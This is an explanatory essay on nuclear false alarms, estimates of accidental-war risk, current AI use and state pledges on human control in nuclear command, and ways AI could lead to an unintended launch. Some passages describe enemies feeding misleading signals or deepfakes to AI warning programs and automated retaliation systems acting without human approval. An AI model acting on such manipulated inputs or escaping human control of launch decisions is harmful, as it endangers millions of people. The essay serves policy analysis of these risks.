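Sagan also argued that organisations learn badly from such events. They tend to blame a cheap chip or a careless worker because otherwise they would have to admit that the design is at fault. In March 1980 Hartinger assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would keep the November alarm from happening again. He may have been right about that failure, but within three months a different one caused another false warning of an attack. Brown warned Carter that some unrelated malfunction might cause the next alarm.

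Others argue that the safeguards include the people and the separate sensors, and that together they worked every time. Brown wrote of the 1979 alarm that "the systems worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater concluded much the same about 1980, because trained people had recognised the computer's error. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge had nearly always been careful. In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Gavin (2020) suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. By contrast, the British research institute Chatham House concludes that the world has been lucky, and that on several occasions individuals prevented disaster by disobeying procedures.

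Both sides can accept that people caught every false alarm, but they disagree about whether people would have caught the same alarms in worse circumstances. Sagan gives the example of a false warning that coincides with a Soviet missile test. This is plausible because the submarine launches of March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed. If the two events had coincided, officers would have seen real launches in the satellite data.

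A political crisis would also weaken the checks. Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command and former missile officer, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Evidence from any two gave it high confidence that an attack was under way. In a severe crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a false warning from one sensor could be enough to reach that level of confidence. NORAD might even treat a broken sensor as a sign of attack, since an enemy could have sabotaged it.

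The danger of a false alarm during a crisis depends partly on where the error arises. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors reported no attack, and the errors arose in the computers and communications that handled their data. Officers could probably have discovered that even in a crisis if they had checked with the sensors first. In 1983, the alarm Petrov received came from an error in the sensor itself. A similar American alarm during a crisis could have met NORAD's standard for high confidence, although a president would still have had to order a launch.

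### Estimating the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how often such alarms might lead to war. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how small failures could combine into a disaster. The disaster at the top of their tree is an American or Russian launch in response to a false warning, and the events that could lead to it are below. The model multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the yearly rates of routes that are each enough on their own.

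In the most direct route, a serious false alarm occurs, officers refer it to the country's leader, and the leader orders a launch. From 1977 to 1983 there were six threat assessment conferences in the United States, or about 0.86 a year. Suppose that officers would refer one such alarm in twenty to the president, and that the president would launch in one case out of three. The yearly risk from American alarms is then:

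0.86 × 1/20 × 1/3 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4%

If the president would launch in only one case in 100, the risk falls to about 0.04%. Nobody can measure the probability that a leader would launch, because none has ever done so after a false alarm. The model therefore starts with every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, then adjusts for the false alarms that did not lead to a launch. After n such alarms, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). If the 1995 alarm is the only one that ever reached a leader in this way, the average is one in three. That figure comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, and many readers will find it too high.

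For crises, the model also includes minor alarms that officers cannot resolve in time. It assumes that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved falls exponentially with time. For example, if officers take two minutes on average to resolve an alarm, the chance that it is still unresolved is 8% after five minutes and 0.7% after ten. A third route to war is nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other country. The model treats this as much less likely to cause a war than ordinary false alarms.

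Because the inputs were so uncertain, Barrett and his co-authors gave the computer ranges for them. The yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis, for instance, ran from 0 to 6%, with 2% the most likely value. The computer drew values from these ranges 10,000 times. The preprint gives these results for the yearly probability of a mistaken launch:

| | A launch is possible even in calm periods | A launch is possible only in a crisis |
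|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of the runs produced very high risks. These ranges are too wide to show whether the danger is tiny or alarming. The model also assumes that Soviet and Russian systems worked much like American ones, and that false alarms have remained about as common as in 1977–1983. The authors thought some of their inputs were probably too high, but they also left out many ways the system could fail.

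The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, because leaders would have more time. If both took their missiles off alert half the time, without the other side knowing when, the median would fall to 0.5%.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

A yearly risk of 0.5% may sound negligible, but it adds up over a lifetime. If the probability of war is p in every year, the probability of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 0.5% and 50 years:

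1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22%

The table applies the same calculation to other risks, including the median and the two ends of the 90% range in Barrett's first case.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.9% | 9% | 36% |
| 7% | 52% | 97% |

The calculation assumes a constant risk, but the real risk rises in a crisis and falls when relations improve. When the yearly risk is uncertain, applying the formula to its average also overstates the danger somewhat. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or zero, the average is 0.5%, but the probability of war within 50 years is just under 20%, lower than the formula gives for a constant 0.5%.

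Decades without a nuclear war rule out very few of the higher estimates. Barrett and colleagues counted 37 years, from 1975 to 2012, in which the warning systems they modelled had been in use without causing a war. If the yearly risk were 8%, the chance of going that long without such a war would be only about 5%, so we can reject any higher risk with 95% confidence. Extending the count to 2026 lowers that limit only to about 6%.

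Below the limit, the record is weak evidence about how large the risk is. With a yearly risk of 2%, the chance of 37 years without a war is 47%. With a risk a hundred times smaller, it is 99%. The peaceful record is therefore only about twice as likely under the smaller risk.

We could learn more from close calls, because there have been many more false alarms than nuclear wars. Bennett, a political scientist, notes that the known cases are a biased and incomplete sample, since governments keep others secret, but thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk. To turn such a list into an estimate of the yearly risk, we would still have to judge how likely each alarm was to end in a launch, which Sagan and his critics disagree about.

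## What does AI do in nuclear command now, and what have states promised?

No government has said that it lets AI decide on a nuclear launch, and there is no public evidence that any does. Most public information about AI in nuclear command concerns the United States, where computers have processed missile warnings for decades and the military is developing newer AI for the same work. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly promised to keep people in control as AI spreads, but some of these promises cover much more of the command system than others.

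### Old automation and newer AI

The computers behind the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 followed rules that programmers had written. A simple rule might raise an alert whenever a satellite sees a heat source above a certain brightness for more than a few seconds. Engineers can read such a rule and work out many of the cases where it will fail. In machine learning, a program learns from examples, such as recordings of missile tests, how to sort signals, and even its makers may be unable to say exactly what rule it has learned. A language model can summarise reports and propose plans, but its output sometimes includes made-up facts.

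People who disagree about whether AI is already in nuclear command often mean different things by "AI". A January 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, uses the word only for systems trained on large amounts of data, which excludes the older automation. It also points out that such systems have little to learn from, because militaries have recorded many rocket launches but never a nuclear missile attack. A program could therefore do well in every exercise and still fail in a real crisis.

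### Warning sensors and data fusion

According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), US early-warning systems detect and track possible missiles partly automatically, and human operators then interpret the results. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force reject false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi also describes proposals to compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and to look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a broken sensor.

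These tools could help with errors like the one in 1983, when a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for rocket motors. They would have done little in 1979 or 1980, because the American sensors were working properly and showed no attack. The false warnings came from the computers and communications equipment that handled the sensors' data.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use, announced plans for AI that would identify missile threats by combining information from many sensors and intelligence sources into one picture, a process called data fusion. Agahi reports that the AI is meant to find connections that human analysts might miss. Because the system is only planned, the announcement is not evidence that AI already does this work in nuclear warning.

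Supporters hope that faster data fusion would give leaders more time. Pranay Vaddi, who used to direct arms control policy at the National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI* that saving even a few minutes would matter a lot. Critics fear that the speed of AI could instead leave people less time to deliberate, as Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament adviser at the United Nations, warned in November 2026 (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

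Either could happen, depending on who benefits from the time the software saves. During the Cold War, a US president would have had about three to seven minutes to decide. If software took two minutes off the officers' work, the president could have five to nine. But the president would gain no time if commanders used those two minutes to launch their missiles earlier, or if an enemy with similar software acted sooner.

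### Planning, communications and launch

Vaddi suggests that AI could also recommend targets during a nuclear war. For example, it might detect that an earlier explosion had destroyed a neighbouring target, making a second warhead unnecessary. He does not claim that the United States has such a system. He also says that no US nuclear missile or bomber currently has the autonomy to choose its own targets after a general order from the president.

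In communications, the publicly known use of AI is defensive. Scharre and Depp (2026), analysts who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told the website War on the Rocks in June that the Pentagon was bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command. But they judged that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses, such as analyzing intelligence, planning conventional operations and office work. The US military had recently used AI for intelligence and planning in its war with Iran.

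That ranking is reassuring about the launch system, but less so about the information that reaches it. American officers have traditionally judged a missile warning partly by intelligence about the enemy's intentions. If a language model summarises reports of Russian troop movements for a general, its summary may influence how the general reads a radar signal an hour later. This could happen without anyone installing AI in the nuclear command network, so a list of the AI systems there would omit the model.

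How far AI has spread beyond these examples is mostly secret. Outsiders don't know what software analyses Russian or Chinese warning data, and they know even less about India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. These requests are useful evidence of China's general priorities, but a government is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive nuclear projects.

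### Perimeter

The system that comes closest to an automated launch is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. Much of what outsiders know comes from interviews with people who worked on it. They describe roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leaders switch the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and shaking ground.
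3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the military's General Staff.
4. If there have been explosions and the General Staff is silent, a few duty officers in a deep bunker receive the authority to launch.
5. If they use it, command rockets take off, carrying radio transmitters in place of warheads, and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

None of these steps needs machine learning, because 1980s electronics could check the conditions. According to some accounts, Perimeter can also launch without the officers, but nobody outside Russia can verify this. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty. Whether Russia has since added AI to it is unknown.

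Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, defended it in a 2009 *Wired* article. He argued that a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, without having to launch before the first warhead landed, because he knew that retaliation would follow even if he died.

This is a serious argument, because fear of losing the ability to retaliate is the main reason for launching on warning. But if the system's sensors and communications failed together, the officers in the bunker would have to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons without being able to consult anyone. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to deter an American attack during the Cold War.

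### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

The United States made the first formal promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy. The country promised to keep "a human in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted similar wording later that year.

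On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and China's leader Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate summaries of the meeting. Vaddi, who had worked in Biden's White House, would not call this an agreement, though many accounts do. He counts even the shared sentence as a success by the standards of arms control between the two countries.

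The Biden–Xi promise is much narrower than the American one of 2022. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the earlier promise also covers the actions that inform that decision. Under the Biden–Xi promise, a state could let AI run every warning sensor and write the president's briefing, as long as a person made the decision.

Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires deliberate human action. Only Congress can change this law, whereas a new president can replace a posture review. However, the section is a statement of policy with no penalties, and its principle of human action applies more to carrying out an order than to the information the president bases it on. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have barred federal spending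 on launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress.

Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president, and India and Pakistan reserve theirs for command authorities led by politicians. Counting these rules, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people decide, though these three did so without making a specific promise about AI. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but adds that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". This may only mean that officers would carry out a plan fixed in advance, but it still commits North Korea to strike without waiting for a human decision.

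### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had introduced. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that states maintain human control and oversight over these systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out AI that by itself starts a decision on using nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding.

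The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six nuclear-armed states voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The table shows how all nine nuclear-armed states voted and the reasons RSIS reports.

| State | Vote | Reason |
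|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | Discussion at the UN was premature, and the nuclear-armed states should talk first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the American, British and French reason |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignored risks outside command systems, and differences between states' practices |
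| India | Abstained | None reported |

The votes against the resolution are weak evidence that these governments want machines to control nuclear weapons. Britain and France opposed it even though it quotes their own promise. Some states that did not vote against it shared part of the opponents' objection. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

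Dislike of international rules probably also influenced the votes. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the American vote with Washington's opposition to global governance of AI. The connection is plausible but indirect, because the American objection he quotes concerned a broader resolution on military AI. RSIS suggests that nuclear-armed states opposed even a non-binding text because it could create expectations about how they should behave.

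Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026. The Assembly does not appear to have voted on a successor resolution by early December. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command and early warning. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the parties' conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

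### What "human control" leaves open

Russia complained when explaining its vote that states had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any promise would be open to "varied interpretations" (United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025)). The complaint is fair, even though Russia had an interest in delay. RSIS, which welcomes the resolution, also says that states still have to work out what counts as control and oversight.

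Suppose a warning program reports 200 incoming missiles and a president has five minutes to respond. The system might let the officers advising the president check the radar data themselves, or it might show them only the program's conclusion and a confidence score of 98%. Both designs satisfy the Biden–Xi promise because the president still decides. But only the first design lets the officers tell the president that the radars show nothing, as officers at Strategic Air Command could have done in 1979.

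It is also unclear how much a single human decision can cover. Vaddi imagines a president approving one general option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and destroy an enemy's mobile missile launchers without further approval. Machines would then have chosen many of the targets. Chris McGuire, the other former official in the ChinaTalk interview, insists that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He expects people to delegate much more after that, perhaps even some later nuclear strikes, although he would favour a clear line against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

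Even a precise promise would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite pictures, but they can't see whether an officer is allowed to question a program, or how long the officer has to do it. To prove it was keeping its word, a state would have to reveal some of its command procedures, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need cooperative agreements to turn the general principle into working safeguards. For instance, an agreement could commit each side to keep a sensor feed that bypasses the AI. The other side might never be able to confirm this, but each state's own engineers would at least know what to build.

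### Would a leader hand over the decision?

The AI Frontiers paper argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. That would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and people who reach high office are usually confident in their own judgement. A democratic leader who proposed delegating it would face a public outcry. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power, and in China the head of the Communist Party holds launch authority as chairman of the Central Military Commission.

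The paper adds that armed forces have little military reason to delegate the decision. AI helps them most when they must repeatedly find and hit moving targets, but most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. An AI would also have no record of past nuclear wars to learn from, and an enemy could try to deceive it with false data.

McGuire's experience supports this view. When he suggested in 2021 that the United States should rule out AI for nuclear decisions, defence officials found the idea odd and asked, "Why would anyone do that?" Biden and Xi may have been able to agree on the wording because the promise required them to give up so little.

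The argument is strongest for a leader who is alive and has time to think. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in case its leaders were killed, and leaders give up no personal power by arranging for retaliation after their deaths. Even so, it left the final step to officers, which suggests that its planners were reluctant to trust a machine completely. A state that feared a sudden attack on its capital might automate that step too, especially if it doubted that its officers would obey.

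The more common reply is that an AI can influence a decision even when a human makes it. Nobody in the White House can see a missile over the Arctic, so the president's judgement about an attack has to start from what sensors, software and officers report. A president could reject every recommendation the AI makes and still rely on its account of what is happening. AI Frontiers says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement, and compares a launch to the choice of a Supreme Court judge, which no president would leave to software. But a president can learn about a candidate for the court first-hand, by meeting her and reading what she has written, and can't do the same with an incoming missile.

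The AI Frontiers paper accepts much of this, warning that AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war by adding to misperception and by enabling weapons that leave less time to respond. It mainly objects to research on what an AI would do if it controlled a nuclear launch, arguing that no leader will ever give an AI that control.

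## How could AI lead to a launch that nobody intended?

AI could contribute to an unintended launch in five main ways. It could produce or spread a false warning, make officers too trusting, leave leaders less time to decide, speed up a conventional war, or run a system that retaliates automatically. Even a president who would never let a machine decide on a launch could still receive a false report from one, or receive a true report too late to think about it.

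Researchers have tested how people respond to advice from machines, but there is no record of AI's effect on a real nuclear crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, concludes that there are logical arguments that AI would raise the risk of nuclear war and that it would not, but too little evidence yet to decide between them.

### A false warning, or a planted one

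In the simplest case, a sensor or program reports an attack that isn't happening, other systems repeat the report, and leaders respond before anyone finds the error. The Cold War false alarms show that the early steps are realistic, although people found those errors in time.

Such alarms are nearly always false because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, the chance of a false alarm is one in 10,000, and a real attack would always set off the alarm. In 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks and 10,000 false alarms, so about 99% of alarms would be false.

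A second sensor makes alarms much more reliable. If satellites and radars each raise a false alarm one day in 10,000, for unrelated reasons, both will do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. An alarm from both is then about 99% likely to be real.

But both sensors may give false alarms for the same reason if one AI program processes their data, as in the data-fusion systems that the Pentagon is planning. If that program misreads both sensors together once in 100,000 days, about 91% of the joint alarms will be false. The officers would mistake the program's error for confirmation from two sensors.

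Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, worries about errors that spread well beyond the warning system. He is a retired US Air Force general who ran Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse intelligence. He writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and that many ordinary intelligence and weapons networks feed into them. For example, an image-recognition program might mistake fuel trucks for mobile missile launchers. A language model might then summarise the images as "missile units dispersing", and another program might raise its estimate that the enemy is preparing to attack. A general would see three reports that agree and may not know that AI produced any of them.

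Someone could also cause the error deliberately. Shanahan's examples are a fake recording of a leader and disinformation, written by language models, that distorts the signs analysts watch for. Horowitz adds that an enemy or a third party might hack a warning program or feed it misleading signals. Both describe possibilities, not recorded cases.

A fake recording could make officers more likely to believe a false alarm on their radar, even though it would not affect the radar itself. If it convinced them that the daily chance of an attack had risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, they would judge an ordinary false alarm from one sensor 91% likely to be a real attack.

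### When officers trust the machine too much

Better software should raise fewer false alarms, but officers may be more inclined to believe the ones that remain. In the table below, AI cuts false alarms tenfold and makes operators twenty times likelier to believe one. A mistaken response means that they treat a false alarm as an attack. (Political leaders would still have to order a launch.)

| | Without AI | With AI |
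|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm each day | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 99% | 91% |
| Chance that operators believe a false alarm | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of a mistaken response each day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Chance of a mistaken response in 50 years | 1.8% | 3.6% |

The risk doubles because trust rises by a larger factor than false alarms fall. If trust rose tenfold, the risk would stay the same, and if it rose only threefold, the risk would fall by 70%. Operators would be right to trust the new system somewhat more, since the chance that an alarm is real has risen from 1% to 9%. But ten out of eleven alarms would still be false, so an alarm would remain a terrible reason to launch nuclear weapons.

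The twentyfold increase is invented, but there is some evidence that people check accurate machines less carefully. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After most answers, participants received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. A little training might therefore make officers more reliant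 on AI, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with members of the public of similar age and education. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, according to the paper's statistical model.

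The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that distrust was more common than excessive trust. That conclusion is doubtful. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the 45% includes rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right. People who kept their answer in those rounds may have been counted as rejecting the advice when they had followed it.

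Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser, human or AI, was described as having "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-judged trust, and it was reasonable given what the cadets had been told. But the description had no connection with the adviser's accuracy in the experiment, so the extra trust did not make the cadets' answers more accurate. Officers who hear that a warning program has passed its tests would have a similar problem if the tests did not resemble a real attack.

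Israeli military personnel were more sceptical. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints the abstract of a study that tested 2,015 of them with a replica of a real AI targeting aid. They tended to distrust the system, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage, but distrusted it less when it explained its recommendations. By contrast, UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of participants let a robot change their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions. The robot's advice was random, and participants knew it could be wrong.

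The Israeli and West Point results are more relevant to armed forces, and they give some reason to think that soldiers do not simply obey machines. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets performed better, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training could be effective. But their experiment can't separate the effect of training from other differences between cadets and the public.

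These results may not carry over to nuclear warning. In the aircraft test, people saw the picture and gave their own answer before getting any advice. An officer who gets a missile warning may have no opinion of her own to compare it with, because everything she knows about the missiles has come through the machine. She would also know that a mistake could kill millions of people, which might make her more careful or more afraid of dismissing a real attack.

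Accidents show that people can trust automated military systems too much or too little. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The normal practice of relying on the automatic settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

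The Patriot accidents also show that individual officers are only part of the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces excessive trust in automation to technical design and organisations as well as users. A careful officer can do little if she is ordered to accept the machine's output or cannot see the original sensor data on her screen.

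### Less time to decide

AI could leave leaders less time to decide by speeding up conventional warfare, even if nobody connected it to a nuclear warning system. Horowitz describes how a government might then fear losing a war, or its leaders, before it could think carefully about using nuclear weapons. It might respond by adopting launch on warning, or pre-delegation, which means authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Either policy would make a false alarm more dangerous, because fewer people would have a chance to catch it.

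Surveillance could have a similar effect. A state usually relies on submarines or mobile missile launchers for its second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If AI helped an enemy track those submarines and launchers, the state might feel that it had to fire its missiles before they could be destroyed.

Horowitz doubts that such tracking will be easy. An attacker would have to follow many launchers at once across a large country and hit them before they moved. At sea, it would need enormous numbers of sensors with better batteries and communications. But a government's fears may grow faster than its enemy's abilities, and Horowitz thinks its perceptions shape its behaviour.

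The danger depends on how much time officers have to check an alarm compared with how much they need. In the model that Barrett and colleagues used for crises, if officers need two minutes on average, an alarm is more than ten times as likely to remain unresolved after five minutes as after ten. But if AI halves both the time available and the average checking time, the chance that an alarm remains unresolved stays the same.

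Time also lets leaders change their minds about how to respond to a real threat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, one of whom argued that delay can calm a crisis. Communication through diplomats and other people is slow, which gives governments chances to hold back. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes, but after several days of discussion he chose a naval blockade. If software had produced a complete strike plan in the first hour, Kennedy would have found it harder to defend waiting, though he could still have declined to use the plan.

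### A conventional war that escalates too fast

An unintended launch could also start with conventional weapons. Suppose an autonomous drone or an AI-assisted strike hits the wrong target, such as a radar that a country uses for both air defence and nuclear warning. The country's leaders suspect that the enemy is disabling their warning systems before a nuclear attack, so they disperse their missiles. The enemy's software detects this and reports it as preparation for a launch. Each side now has real evidence that the other is getting ready, although neither wanted a nuclear war.

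Armed forces already use AI to speed up conventional attacks. The Maven Smart System combines data and helps to identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used it in the 2026 war with Iran to give commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. Before the war, an Army unit of 20 people had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

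This is evidence that AI sped up targeting in general, but it does not establish what part, if any, AI played in the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Investigators could blame the software only if they showed that it proposed the school as a target or supplied false information about it. Blaming automation bias would also require showing that somebody accepted the output without enough checking. The war was also not a test of whether such attacks lead to nuclear escalation between nuclear-armed states, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

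The usual analogy for automated escalation is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Nobody planned the crash. It resulted from trading programs that each followed their own rules. US regulators reported that year that one program, which was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell still faster.

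During the flash crash, the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled some of the trades. The analogy understates the danger of a military clash, because nobody has the authority to pause two navies and nobody can cancel a missile strike after it happens. But it exaggerates how quickly a clash could escalate, because trading programs could make thousands of trades without human approval, while ships take hours to move and nuclear weapons normally need an order from a leader. The flash crash is therefore better evidence for the possibility of a sudden clash between drones than for that of a sudden nuclear war.

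The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, has used a war game to explore how much freedom to give such weapons. National security experts advised on a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which US forces had an AI-enabled defensive system. A game like this can show how experts weigh protecting a crew against the danger of an accidental clash. But its designers decide what the weapon does, so the game can't measure how often a real one would make a mistake, and the players know that nobody will die. Even if a defensive weapon fired by mistake, people would still have to make several decisions before a nuclear launch.

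### Threats that carry themselves out

A state might automate its nuclear retaliation because it fears that an attack would kill its leaders, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. It might also do so because threats against another nuclear-armed state are hard to believe, since carrying them out would invite a devastating reply. A threat is more credible if a computer will carry it out regardless, but a faulty sensor or a hacker could then start a war that the leader only meant to threaten.

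In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes such threats work better. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and President Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, a Russian AI system will launch automatically if it detects NATO launching missiles or deploying strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this system is on.

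The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of British citizens and then on British Members of Parliament (MPs). Each citizen read one version, while each MP read both. The table shows the effect of automation.

| | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Up by 12 percentage points | Up | No difference (about 39% either way) |
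| Support for defying the threat | Down | No statistically significant change | Down by about 9 points |
| Belief that Russia might launch by accident | Up by 13 points | Up | No significant difference |

The first group read that a computer would make the final decision. The researchers removed this sentence for the other two groups because people might be able to override a real system. In the first group, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the ordinary threat.

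The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but with only 117 MPs and several questions, chance could also account for part of the result.

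*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article for general readers, describes the effects as "meaningful but modest", and many respondents did not change their views at all. In a real crisis, a government might not believe that the system existed. The state claiming to have it could not easily prove this without revealing the software, and it would have a reason to bluff, because a successful bluff would spare it the danger of a malfunction.

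The experiment gives some evidence that automation could tempt a leader, but it did not measure how often an automated system would launch by mistake. In the invented warning example, officers with the improved software believed one false alarm in five. If a machine acted on every false alarm, the chance of a mistaken launch in a 30-day crisis would be about 0.03%. That estimate assumes the machine looks only for nuclear attacks. The system in the Estonia scenario also responds to ordinary missiles and aircraft, which fly far more often, so it would have many more chances to make a mistake.

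The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019 show how a machine can act on bad data. In each, a faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control in time. The pilots at least had controls they could use to counter the system, but a leader who wants an automated nuclear threat to be fully convincing has a reason to remove human controls.

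### How AI could lower the risk

AI could also make several of these chains of events less likely, since faster detection and fewer false alarms would give officers more time for each warning. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make mistakes too, so replacing some human work with software could improve a warning system. Shanahan, despite his worries, accepts that AI could help verify arms-control agreements and make warheads safer. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting also suggested using AI to predict when equipment needs maintenance and to find weaknesses in computer systems before an enemy does.

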